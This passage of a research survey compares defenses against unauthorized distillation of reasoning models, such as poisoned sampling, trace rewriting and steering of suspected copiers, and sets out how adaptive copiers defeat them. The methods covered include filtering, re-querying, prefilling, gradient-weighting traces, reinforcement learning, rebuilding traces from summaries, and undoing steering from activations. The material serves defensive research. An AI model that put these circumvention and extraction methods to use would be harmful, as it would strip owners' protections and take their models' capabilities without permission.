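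Li and colleagues found that a hundred training steps were enough to defend a teacher model. When they trained on GSM8K, the teachers' accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +2.1 points across the reported tests. They compared each distilled student with the same model before distillation. A Llama student with about a billion parameters, distilled from the defended 7-billion-parameter teacher, lost 12.9 points on GSM8K and 20.8 on MATH. A Gemma student of similar size lost 39.0 points on a test of commonsense questions, although the defense was trained only on mathematics.

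The defense is sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. Li and colleagues used 0.00003 by default. At 0.00001 the protection was modest, and at 0.0001 the performance of both the teacher and the student fell to near zero. When the defense works as intended, the traces contain many expressions of doubt and needless rechecks. Li and colleagues report that in rare failures the reasoning turns into meaningless mixed-language text.

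Later teams found such failures more common. Xinhang Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rate 150 traces on MATH problems from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The original traces averaged 4.01, those from antidistillation sampling 2.71 and those from DOGe 2.40. Long runs of repeated phrases appeared early in DOGe's traces. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, applied both defenses to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher and found that DOGe's text broke down late in the response instead. A student trained on DOGe's output before the broken responses were filtered out scored 91% on GSM8K, because the early part of each response was intact and already contained the solution. Defenses of this kind evidently need retuning for each teacher, since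 a setting tuned for one may give another little protection.

Fang and colleagues' logit matrix acts immediately after this layer. Their student models trained on the datasets' published solutions and the teacher's logits for them, so the results don't show what happens to a copier who has only the teacher's text. The defense also had a smaller effect on MMLU than on mathematics. On MMLU, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 52.6% without the teacher, 55.3% with distillation from the original logits and 54.0% with the altered ones, so the defense removed about half the gain. Antidistillation sampling should be harder to reverse than a fixed matrix, because its disturbance changes with each token and depends on a proxy model the copier never sees.

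### Rewriting the trace afterward

An owner can also let the teacher reason normally, then edit the trace before the customer sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues used a second language model to do the editing. In the simplest version, they instructed it to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the right answer. They then automated the search for a better instruction. One model proposed instructions, the editing model applied each to 100 problems, and three proxy students trained on the results. Each instruction was scored by how much accuracy the students lost. The highest-scoring instruction was to recast the reasoning in esoteric, formal and densely technical language.

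After training on GSM8K traces rewritten this way, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 13.6%, compared with 74.9% after training on clean traces. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 8.6% instead of 57.7%. Training on final answers alone didn't help the copier, since the same two students then scored 6.1% and 5.2%.

The 61-point drop overstates what the owner gains, though. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 59% when trained on the published solutions alone. The training recipes and test sets differed somewhat, but against that baseline the defense removes only about 16 points of benefit. The 61-point figure is a better estimate for tasks with no public solutions.

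The teacher's reported gains, about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH, came from the rewriter correcting its mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. An owner protecting its best model has no model 17 times larger to use as a rewriter. The effect on the student was still strong in the more relevant tests, where the rewriter was no larger than the teacher. When both had 7 billion parameters, the Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 30.2% and the teacher's from 88.8% to 88.1%. When both had 120 billion, the student's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9% and the teacher's barely changed.

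Why it works is less clear. When Ma, Yeoh and colleagues told the teacher itself to solve the problems in dense technical language, students trained on the result came within 3 points of the accuracy of those trained on clean traces. Jargon alone therefore does little harm, and the damage probably comes from steps that the rewriter drops or blurs when it restates a finished solution. The rating model gave the rewritten traces 3.83, close to the original 4.01. But the winning instruction asks for text that a non-specialist would struggle to follow, and many people who pay to see a model's reasoning are not specialists.

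Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, tried to keep the trace readable by changing only what a student needs and a person doesn't. Their starting point is that training on a token the student already expects changes little. With student probabilities $p_i$ and the teacher's token $y$, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is

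$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y.$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the squared norm of the training gradient with respect to the student's logits is 0.02 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 90% and 1.62 if it gave the token 10%, about 80 times as much. Ding and colleagues, who developed a method called PART, found that the unexpected tokens in reasoning traces include a lot of self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words give a reader almost no information but have a large influence on training, so PART removes them.

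It also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. People often read mathematics in this order, with the lemma before its proof. But a language model writes from left to right, so a student trained on such traces has to state each conclusion before deriving it.

Ding and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to rewrite the teacher's traces, which adds about 4% more computation relative to a large teacher such as DeepSeek-R1. Across benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, students trained on the rewritten traces averaged 6 to 12 points lower than students trained on the originals. On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.9% instead of 54.2%, and a 14-billion-parameter student scored 25.8% instead of 43.8%. More data didn't make up for the loss. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 rewritten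 traces, and 49.9% after training on only 17,000 original traces from a different collection. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

PART weakened students less than the technical rewriting did, but PART's students were also larger, and they stayed useful. PART also leaves an obvious trace. Self-talk words made up 2.9% of the original text and 0.4% of the rewritten text, so a simple word count can tell the two apart in most cases. Ding and colleagues present this as a way for owners to recognize a model that has learned from their output. A copier can use the same count to detect the rewriting.

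Deleting a few well-chosen sentences is harder to notice. *Protecting the Trace*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, treats the problem as a game in which the owner commits to a defense and the copier then chooses the training method that works best against it. After the teacher has finished writing, the paper's method, TraceGuard, corrupts the sentences that matter most to the teacher's reasoning. It doesn't require fine-tuning or a proxy student.

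*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in more detail. Interpretability researchers had found that some sentences, called thought anchors, influence the rest of a trace far more than others. To locate them, the method finds attention heads (the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier text) that repeatedly attend to the same few sentences. It scores each sentence by the attention it gets from these heads and deletes up to a fixed number of sentences. It starts with those that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, since removing them leaves the facts and calculations in place.

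The idea depends on students learning to rely on the same sentences as the teacher, but the evidence for this is modest. On MATH traces, the rank correlation between the sentence scores of a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it, so most of the agreement existed before the student had seen any of the teacher's output. Hartman and colleagues still report that the deletions consistently weakened distillation for two teachers and four kinds of student.

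### Steering suspected copiers

All these defenses change the text every customer receives. Ngo and Chattopadhyay wanted a defense that affects only accounts the owner suspects of distillation, and found that changing the teacher's activations while it generates text achieves this with little compute.

They first had the teacher, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with 48 layers, answer 200 problems normally and then again in an unhelpful style. For each response they averaged the activations at a given layer over all its tokens. The average difference between the styled and the normal responses gives a direction for that style, which they scaled to length 1 and called $\hat v$. To steer a new response, the owner replaces the activation $h$ of each token at that layer with

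$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v.$$

Multiplying by the length of $h$ keeps the push proportional to the size of the activations. The strength $\alpha$ was between 0.03 and 0.1 at each of two layers per style.

Steering pushes the teacher into one of four styles. In the scratchpad style, it thinks aloud in informal prose. In the distractor style, it starts with a digression about an unrelated subject, and in the dead-end style, it follows a wrong method to a wrong answer before starting again. In the jargon style, it uses dense technical vocabulary. A keyed hash of details such as the user ID and the time picks the style for each request, so a copier who sends the same question twice may get two different styles. Steering normally stops after 50 to 150 tokens so that the teacher can return to the problem. Without this limit, the teacher could ramble on in the distractor style and never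 answer.

Steering doesn't pass through the prompt, so a user can't undo it simply by instructing the teacher to write differently. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay told the teacher to use no jargon and to write in plain everyday English, the instruction canceled a jargon style that came from a prompt, but the steered teacher kept writing jargon.

Students trained on a mixture of the four styles lost about 6 to 12 points on GSM8K and on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini lost 9 points or more on both, and Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost 6 to 7. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions. It also varied widely between styles. The distractor style alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score by up to 32 points, and the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other. An owner could use the most harmful style more often, but a single style would be easier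 for a copier to recognize. The ranking of styles also varied between students. A Llama student lost more points from the scratchpad style than from the dead-end style.

One serious limit of the defense is its need for a good detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assumed and didn't build. They trained students on data in which only some of the teacher's responses had been steered. With a quarter or half steered, accuracy was about the same as with none, and the damage became pronounced only at 75% and above. A copier therefore only needs to keep about half its traffic from being flagged, which seems achievable for an operation on the scale Anthropic described, with some 24,000 accounts. They also left open how much the steering would harm legitimate customers whom the detector flags by mistake, and the dead-end style would deliberately give those customers wrong reasoning.

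The other limit is that a copier can clean the text. An older paraphrasing program didn't help the students. But when Ngo and Chattopadhyay had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite the traces in a plain, consistent tone and drop anything irrelevant, students could learn from them easily again. The instruction was generic and didn't mention the styles. Distractor, dead-end and jargon responses became better training material than before, which the researchers attributed to their length, since the rewriter could cut the padding and keep the detail. The rewriter here was slightly larger than the teacher, an advantage a copier wouldn't have against a leading commercial model. But cutting a digression is much easier than solving the problem, so a weaker rewriter would probably be enough.

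### What each design costs the owner

The table covers the designs described in enough detail to compare. It omits student losses because the studies used different students, teachers and baselines.

| Method | Where it acts | Proxy student | Cost to the teacher's accuracy | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling, Savani and colleagues | Choice of each token | Runs with every token | Adjustable; 1 point on GSM8K at a mild setting | About double with a half-size proxy |
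| DOGe, Li and colleagues | Last layer | Only in training | From a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 2.1 | None per token, but sometimes much longer output |
| Logit matrix, Fang and colleagues | Logits | Only in training | 3.4 points on MATH | One low-rank matrix product per token |
| Technical rewriting, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues | Finished trace | Only to choose the instruction | Under 1 point with a rewriter of the teacher's size | A second model writes the whole trace again |
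| PART, Ding and colleagues | Finished trace | None | None, since the answer stays the same | About 4% |
| Anchor deletion, Hartman and colleagues | Finished trace | None | None, since the answer stays the same | One more teacher pass over the trace |
| Style steering, Ngo and Chattopadhyay | Activations at two layers | None | Small, and only for flagged users | About 18% more time |

Ngo and Chattopadhyay timed style steering by running four versions of the Gemma teacher on 20 GSM8K problems. The undefended version took 200 seconds and the steered one 236. Antidistillation sampling took 719 seconds, partly because its answers were twice as long. Its speed per token fell by only about a third because the proxy was much smaller than the teacher, so Savani and colleagues' estimate of double the computing doesn't apply to every setup. DOGe matched the undefended teacher's speed per token but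 took 1,107 seconds because its answers averaged 1,465 tokens instead of 247. Longer answers cost the owner more to generate and make customers wait longer.

A defense that uses a proxy also assumes that the copier's student resembles the proxy, though the resemblance does not seem to need to be close. In Savani and colleagues' tests, a defense using a Qwen proxy harmed Llama students, and Li and colleagues gained less than 1 point of extra protection by adding a second proxy. However, DOGe's proxies need the same tokenizer as the teacher, which in practice means choosing them from the teacher's model family. All the students in those two studies had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Of the methods here, only PART has results on students as large as 32 billion.

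## Do text defenses hold when the copier adapts?

Researchers have mostly tested text defenses against a copier that sends each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A real copier would look at the text first. It could delete nonsense, ask again where an answer looked wrong, or have another model rewrite the traces. The owner can't see or prevent the deleting and rewriting, which happen on the copier's own computers. Copiers also have good reason to expect tampering, since the three US agencies publicly recommended it in their joint advisory.

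### What it means to break a defense

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) compares distillation defenses with earlier protections, such as the filters artists apply to their pictures to stop image generators from imitating them, and safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. These protections did well against fixed attacks but failed once other researchers designed attacks with the defense in mind.

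Libon and colleagues argue that we can't say whether a defense works without specifying what the copier can do. They propose describing the copier by its query budget (the number of requests it can send), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has) and an interface profile. The distinction between the two budgets matters because good prompts are hard to produce in bulk, while resending an old one costs only money. The interface profile covers what the service lets a customer set, what the owner does to a response before returning it, and whether the customer gets anything besides text, such as probabilities. They set no limit on the copier's own computing, because the owner can't control it.

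Whether a defense succeeds also depends on what the student is compared with. A student may learn less from defended text than it would from undefended text and still perform better than it did before distillation, which leaves the copier a reason to use the teacher.

### Simple edits against a naive copier

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of editing a teacher's finished text against a copier that does nothing to counter them. An edit that fails in this test should also fail against a copier that tries harder. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with thinking mode off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang saved the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts on mathematics, code and open-ended requests, then applied each edit to those same answers.

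The edits were paraphrasing at three strengths, replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and removing the reasoning. The table gives percent correct for mathematics and code and a score out of 10 for conversation. The last column shows how the same edit affected the teacher's own mathematics, which a paying customer would notice.

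| Edit | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 63.4 to 69.4 | 90.2 to 92.7 | 8.08 to 8.41 | 72.2 to 78.4 |
| Wrong answers | 65.6 to 66.6 | 89.0 to 93.9 | 7.63 to 7.84 | 60.0 to 75.4 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75.2 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
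| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only defense that greatly lowered the student's mathematics score. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect, and the student did slightly better at mathematics under the strongest version than with no defense. Jiang's paraphraser was told to stay correct, but the rewriter that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues used was not, and it probably worked by dropping or blurring steps. Putting wrong answers in 30% of the responses lowered the student's mathematics score by 1.2 points and the teacher's by about 18, so it hurt the owner's model far more than the copy.

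Losing the reasoning did not hurt the student's performance on code. Its score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, but the gain is about four of the 164 test problems, so it is probably noise. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the finished answer.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret because removing the reasoning also reduced the teacher's accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6%. If the edit had only cut the working from finished responses, the answers should have survived. Either the edit lost or garbled many answers, or the teacher had to answer without working. In both cases the student probably trained on many bad answers as well as short ones, so its drop to 31.4% is weak evidence about commercial models, which reason in full and then hide the trace. This student also did worse than the same model before distillation, as Jiang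 notes, so a copier would discard it.

### Cleaning the text and asking again

Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choice of tokens, so it is a better test of whether a well-designed defense can hold when the copier adapts. Libon and colleagues repeated Savani and colleagues' experiment on grade-school mathematics, with the same teacher, proxy and student. They looked at five strengths of the defense, all mild enough to leave the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

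The altered traces often contained long repeated passages. Libon and colleagues deleted these before training, which required no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defense works. In the original evaluation, the student scored lower after training on traces from the stronger defense settings than it did without distillation. After the deletion, it scored higher than it did without distillation at all five defense strengths.

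They then gave the copier more queries than prompts, so it could ask again when an answer was wrong. With 5,231 prompts and at least twice as many queries, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest defense strengths. The largest budget they tried, four queries per prompt, comes to about 21,000 queries. Anthropic counted millions of exchanges in the campaigns it described, so a serious copier could easily send that many.

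Ordinary customers also have a reason to ask the same question several times when a defense makes the teacher less accurate. If the teacher gets a question right 70% of the time, a customer needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries on average to get a right answer. Libon and colleagues therefore set the copier's budget to the number of queries a customer would need under the same defense, which they call the matched-utility budget. A stronger defense raises this budget because it lowers the teacher's accuracy. At the higher defense strengths, the student recovered almost completely within this budget. Asking again had almost no effect on students of an undefended teacher, so the extra queries were mainly repairing the damage from the defense.

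Some services let customers write the opening words of the model's reply. When Libon and colleagues supplied a single ordinary word this way, the student gained about 5 more points at every query budget, and at the larger budgets it nearly matched a student of undefended text across the whole range. They attribute this to the teacher's output being much less noisy after a plausible start. Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it. The same defense could therefore fail on one company's service and do somewhat better on another's.

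The copier in these tests knew which answers were wrong because the problems have published solutions. Without a way to check answers, it could still delete repeated passages but would find it much harder to decide which questions to ask again.

### Training on the useful traces

*The Distillation Game* treats distillation as a game between a model's owner and a copier. The owner may alter the teacher's outputs, but only within a set distance of the originals, so that they stay useful. The copier sends no extra queries and only decides how much weight to give each trace, so it can then concentrate on the altered outputs that teach the most.

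For a fixed defense, the copier's best choice is to weight each trace exponentially by its value. In practice it does this within each small batch of training data,

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s v_j}}{\sum_k e^{s v_k}}, \qquad v_j = -\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)\big\rangle,$$

where $x_j$ is a prompt, $y_j$ the teacher's response, $\theta$ the student's weights and $\ell$ its loss on clean examples of the task. The value $v_j$ measures how quickly a small training step on that trace would lower the loss. The constant $s$ sets how selective the copier is, and at zero all traces count equally. With $s=1$ and four traces worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

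Antidistillation sampling uses the same inner product with the opposite sign to find tokens that harm a student. The owner can only estimate this inner product from a proxy, but the copier can compute it for the student it is actually training. The copier's information advantage comes from the way the defense works.

The researchers used the same teacher, proxy and student as Savani and colleagues and averaged three training runs. They also tried a cheaper defense of their own, called Product-of-Experts, which multiplies the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities for each token,

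$$q(x \mid c) \propto p_T(x \mid c)^{1-\gamma}\; p_S(x \mid c)^{\gamma},$$

with $p_T$ for the teacher, $p_S$ for the proxy student and $\gamma$ for the proxy's share. The formula comes from the same game. If an output's value to a student is the gap between the teacher's log-probability and the proxy's, then the owner's best response is to make outputs with a large gap less likely. The table gives percent accuracy and the time the teacher took to generate its responses, relative to no defense.

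| Task | Defense | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, weighted traces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

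On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling made the naive copier's student lose 23 points and the adaptive copier's student only 5, about as much as the teacher lost. On MATH, the naive copier's student lost 6 points and the adaptive copier's about 2. Weighting didn't help students trained on undefended traces, so it seems to repair the defense's damage rather than improve training in general. Simple filtering also helped, but much less than weighting. To compute $\ell$, the copier needs clean worked examples of the task, which are easy to find for school mathematics but harder to find for the specialized skills an owner might most want to protect.

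The difference between the two defenses is within the variation between runs, so the one that needs less compute looks better. A language model also rated its traces higher on how well a reader could check each step. But the formula can suppress the steps that make a leading model better than a small one. Suppose the teacher gives a clever next step 90% and an ordinary one 10%, while the proxy gives them 20% and 80%. At $\gamma=0.65$, the value used on GSM8K, the clever step drops to 47%. The defense therefore reduces the advantage that customers pay for, and the loss would probably grow with the gap between teacher and proxy.

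Because the copier in this study neither asked again nor rewrote anything, the researchers regard their figures as a lower bound on what a determined copier could recover. They propose testing any new defense against an adaptive student and reporting the defense's running cost and the quality of its traces along with the student's score. Libon and colleagues want designers to report results for several query budgets and interfaces, and to test a defense again whenever the service around it changes. They worry that an owner who trusts a weak test may be worse off than one with no defense, because the owner will stop looking for something better.

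### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Even the adaptive copiers in these tests stop after imitation. Developers of reasoning models usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the student writes many answers to each question and training makes the correct ones more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much protection defenses still give after that step.

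They first measured how much distillation helps a copier that can do reinforcement learning anyway. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The teachers were larger Qwen2.5 models already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
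| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning worked best for every student. Javaheri and colleagues explain this by the chance that a student solves a problem at least once in many attempts. A student that succeeds 2% of the time has a $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Distillation raised this chance more than reinforcement learning did, because imitating a teacher spreads the student's probability over more ways of answering. Reinforcement learning can then find the rare correct answers and make them common. A student trained on bad traces may therefore lose little, as long as it sometimes gets hard problems right.

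The researchers trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After distillation, all three students did worse than one trained on unprotected traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% settings had almost caught up, and they did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the 86% setting left lasting damage, and at that strength the teacher was nearly useless. Even a 10% cut is probably more than an owner would accept, so a realistic setting would likely protect less.

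The choice of student weakens this evidence somewhat. In the table, distillation gave the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only 1.3 points more than reinforcement learning alone, so the defense had little gain to remove and the poisoned students had little to recover. The Llama and Gemma students gained 6 to 7 points from distillation, so testing one of them would have shown more clearly whether a defense can prevent the copier from getting that gain.

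Javaheri and colleagues also report that when the defense was strong enough to hurt the student, it usually hurt the teacher a good deal too. Savani and colleagues found a better tradeoff with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Javaheri and colleagues used much smaller models, which may explain the difference, but nobody has repeated the reinforcement-learning test at the larger size.

### Are summaries safer than full traces?

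Antidistillation sampling is still mostly a research method, but summaries already protect the leading commercial models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let their models reason in full, then return a summary of that reasoning with the complete final answer. This avoids the loss of accuracy in Jiang's test because the reasoning itself is unchanged. Libon and colleagues also cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The code showed that Claude Code summarizes the reasoning between an agent's actions and that Anthropic's service can insert fake tool descriptions into a session.

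Javaheri and colleagues found that summarizing a model's traces protected it less than it seemed to. They started with an open model, for which they had the full traces. They used a small model to rebuild approximate traces from the summaries and final answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on either the rebuilt traces or the originals. The student trained on rebuilt traces did worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the gap essentially disappeared on the two harder problem sets. They left grade-school problems out of this comparison because copiers are likely to target difficult problems, where the teacher is far ahead of the student. They also note that training on rebuilt traces sometimes made students forget more of the grade-school material.

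They got similar results with the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return to customers. The study also included Gemini Flash 3.6, but without full traces for comparison. The researchers told all three companies the results before publishing. *The Distillation Game* also reports that students trained on commercial summaries learned a fair amount even without reinforcement learning.

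OpenAI reached a less worrying conclusion about summaries. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, has a section on why protecting exact reasoning traces matters. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those trained on the exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after light reinforcement learning.

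The two results need not conflict. Javaheri and colleagues also measured a gap at first, but it closed during a full course of reinforcement learning, and a lighter course might leave part of it open. Their students trained on traces rebuilt from the summaries, while OpenAI's may have trained on the summaries themselves. The tasks also differed. A mathematics solution is often short enough that a summary and a complete answer determine most of the steps. In a long coding task, much of the useful reasoning is about which file to open or which explanation of a bug to try next, and a high-level summary could easily omit it.

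The student's size may also matter. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the compute to use reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters. Even with full traces and reinforcement learning, their Llama student solved only 19% to 24% of the harder problems. A student this weak may be unable to use the finer detail in a full trace, but one close to the teacher's level might gain a lot from it. Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries to leak useful information in coding tasks too, but they tested only mathematics. The most informative experiment would train large students on either full traces or summaries from long coding tasks, then give them a full course of reinforcement learning.

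Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The effect on students could be smaller, since this measures only the quantity of text. If the cut applied to a campaign of 16 million exchanges, 160,000 to 1.6 million would remain. That is far more than any student in the studies above trained on, although those students learned much narrower skills.

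O'Shei reports that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also leaks much less protected reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra. How much this protects OpenAI depends on whether copiers learn nearly as much from summaries as from full traces, which remains unsettled, as noted above. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for those tokens and need to read them to notice when an agent is going astray, and a summary may leave out the step that would have warned them.

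## Does protecting the outputs also protect the hidden layers?

The defenses described so far protect a model's final outputs, either probabilities or text. Activations are computed earlier, so a defense can protect them only if it changes the layers that compute them. Most published defenses act after those layers.

### What nasty training does to the activations

Ma and colleagues examined this for one nasty teacher, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's final layer turns an activation of 512 numbers into logits for ten classes. They plotted these activations for the nasty network and a normal one with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbors together. The classes formed similar clusters in both plots, but the nasty network's logits had shifted heavily. Their conclusion that the training mainly changes the final layer rests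 on these plots.

The nasty loss adjusts every layer, so the procedure doesn't guarantee this result, but the result fits older evidence. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared ResNet-50 image classifiers trained with different classification losses. Their representations were very similar in most layers and differed only in the last few blocks. A new training objective at the output seems to change the nearby layers most.

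Suppose the last activation for a picture of a cat has only two numbers, (2, 1). A normal final layer has a row of weights for each class, say (3, 0) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 0) for truck. Multiplying each row by the activation gives the logits 6, 2 and 0. A nasty final layer with the rows (3, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 1) produces 6, 0 and 5 from the same activation, which are the misleading logits from the earlier cat and truck example.

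A copier who can read the activation (2, 1) doesn't need either set of logits. They can train a student to reproduce the activation, then replace the misleading output layer with a new one fitted on labeled pictures. For the CIFAR-10 network, the new layer would have 5,130 weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole network. A copier without labeled pictures could use the nasty teacher's top answers as labels.

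Students can learn well this way from ordinary teachers. Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, trained the student's backbone (the layers before its final classifier) only to match the teacher's activations. This raised accuracy by up to 15% over standard methods across three image datasets and four teacher-student pairs.

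No published experiment appears to distill a student from a nasty teacher's activations. The t-SNE plots can't replace one because they only show that classes such as cats and trucks stay apart. A student gains from finer detail, such as which cats look a little like dogs, and two networks can separate the classes equally well while keeping different amounts of that detail. A direct test would be to freeze the nasty teacher's hidden layers, fit a new final layer on the true labels and distill from the result, which would take little compute.

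Ma and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it into pictures that a trained network recognizes. This method produced realistic pictures from a normal ResNet-34, but distorted noise and false class features from a nasty one. The difference might reflect damage to the hidden layers, but the altered logits alone could also explain it, because the method works through the whole network, including the final layer.

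Jandial and colleagues made similar plots for the stronger teachers they built by repeating the nasty training. The classes again separated about as well as in a normal network. The researchers left to future work the case where a copier has the model's activations or weights.

The defense from Ye and colleagues may protect the hidden layers a little more, although they considered only attacks that use logits. Their training makes the network give all pictures of a class nearly the same probabilities, and the network might do this by giving them nearly the same last activation. Even then, part of the activation could still vary. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so with 100 classes they depend on at most 99 directions in activation space. A ResNet-50's last activation has 2,048 numbers, which leaves at least 1,949 directions in which two pictures of the same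 class can differ without affecting the loss.

### Why most language-model defenses leave activations unchanged

The answer is clearer for DOGe, which does not protect the hidden layers. Li and colleagues froze every layer of the teacher except the last, so the defended model computes exactly the same hidden activations as the original on any text a researcher supplies. They argue that the protection would survive a release of the model's weights because it is part of them. That seems wrong for a copier who uses more than the outputs. With the weights, the copier could fit a new last layer on ordinary text, or train a student on the activations without using the last layer.

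Antidistillation sampling doesn't change any weights. Savani and colleagues rely on the hidden proxy to make the disturbance hard to undo, but that secrecy is useless once the owner also returns final-layer activations. If $h$ is the activation after the model's last normalization step and $U$ is the output matrix, then

$$U h = \text{the logits before the defense adds its scores.}$$

In the earlier example about Betty and her wallet, a copier with $h$ and $U$ would recover the teacher's original next-word probabilities. It could train on those soft labels, or drop passages where the teacher would rarely have picked the sampled token. It could also write its own clean traces by sampling a token from the recovered probabilities, adding it to the text and requesting the next activation, though this would take one request per token. A copier without $U$ could still train its student to match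 $h$ and fit the student's own output matrix on ordinary text.

The same argument applies to the logit matrix from Fang and colleagues, which acts after the activations, and to methods that edit a finished trace, such as the sentence deletion in Hartman and colleagues. With trace editing, if the owner returns final-layer activations for the original trace, a copier with the output matrix could also use them to compute next-token probabilities and recover much of the removed text. Hidden reasoning behind a summary would leak in the same way. The owner could instead run the model on the edited trace and return those activations, but researchers would then be studying how the model processes text it didn't write.

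Style steering is the exception, since Ngo and Chattopadhyay change the activations themselves. They do this to change the text, and even at the highest strength they used, the steered activation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with the original at that layer. A student trained to match the steered activation would learn almost the same thing as one trained on the original, although later layers could amplify the difference. Layers before the steered one don't change when the text is the same.

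A copier could also remove the steering. If it had activations for the same text from a flagged account and an unflagged one, their difference would give the direction $\hat v$ and the strength $\alpha$. The length $r$ of the original activation would then be the positive solution of

$$(1-\alpha^2)\,r^2 + 2\alpha\,(\tilde h \cdot \hat v)\,r - \|\tilde h\|^2 = 0,$$

and subtracting $\alpha r \hat v$ from the steered activation $\tilde h$ would restore the original. Nobody has tried this, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay assumed that the copier sees only text.

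The reinforcement-learning defense from Zhan and colleagues retrains the model, so it could change the model's activations on a researcher's text. Nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

### Could training make the hidden layers misleading?

An owner could aim at the hidden layers directly by adapting the nasty loss so that it pushes the protected model's activations away from those of a normal twin:

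$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \mu \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{h_l}{\|h_l\|} - \frac{a_l}{\|a_l\|} \right\|^2,$$

where $h_l$ and $a_l$ are the activations of the protected model and the twin at layer $l$ on the same input, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the push.

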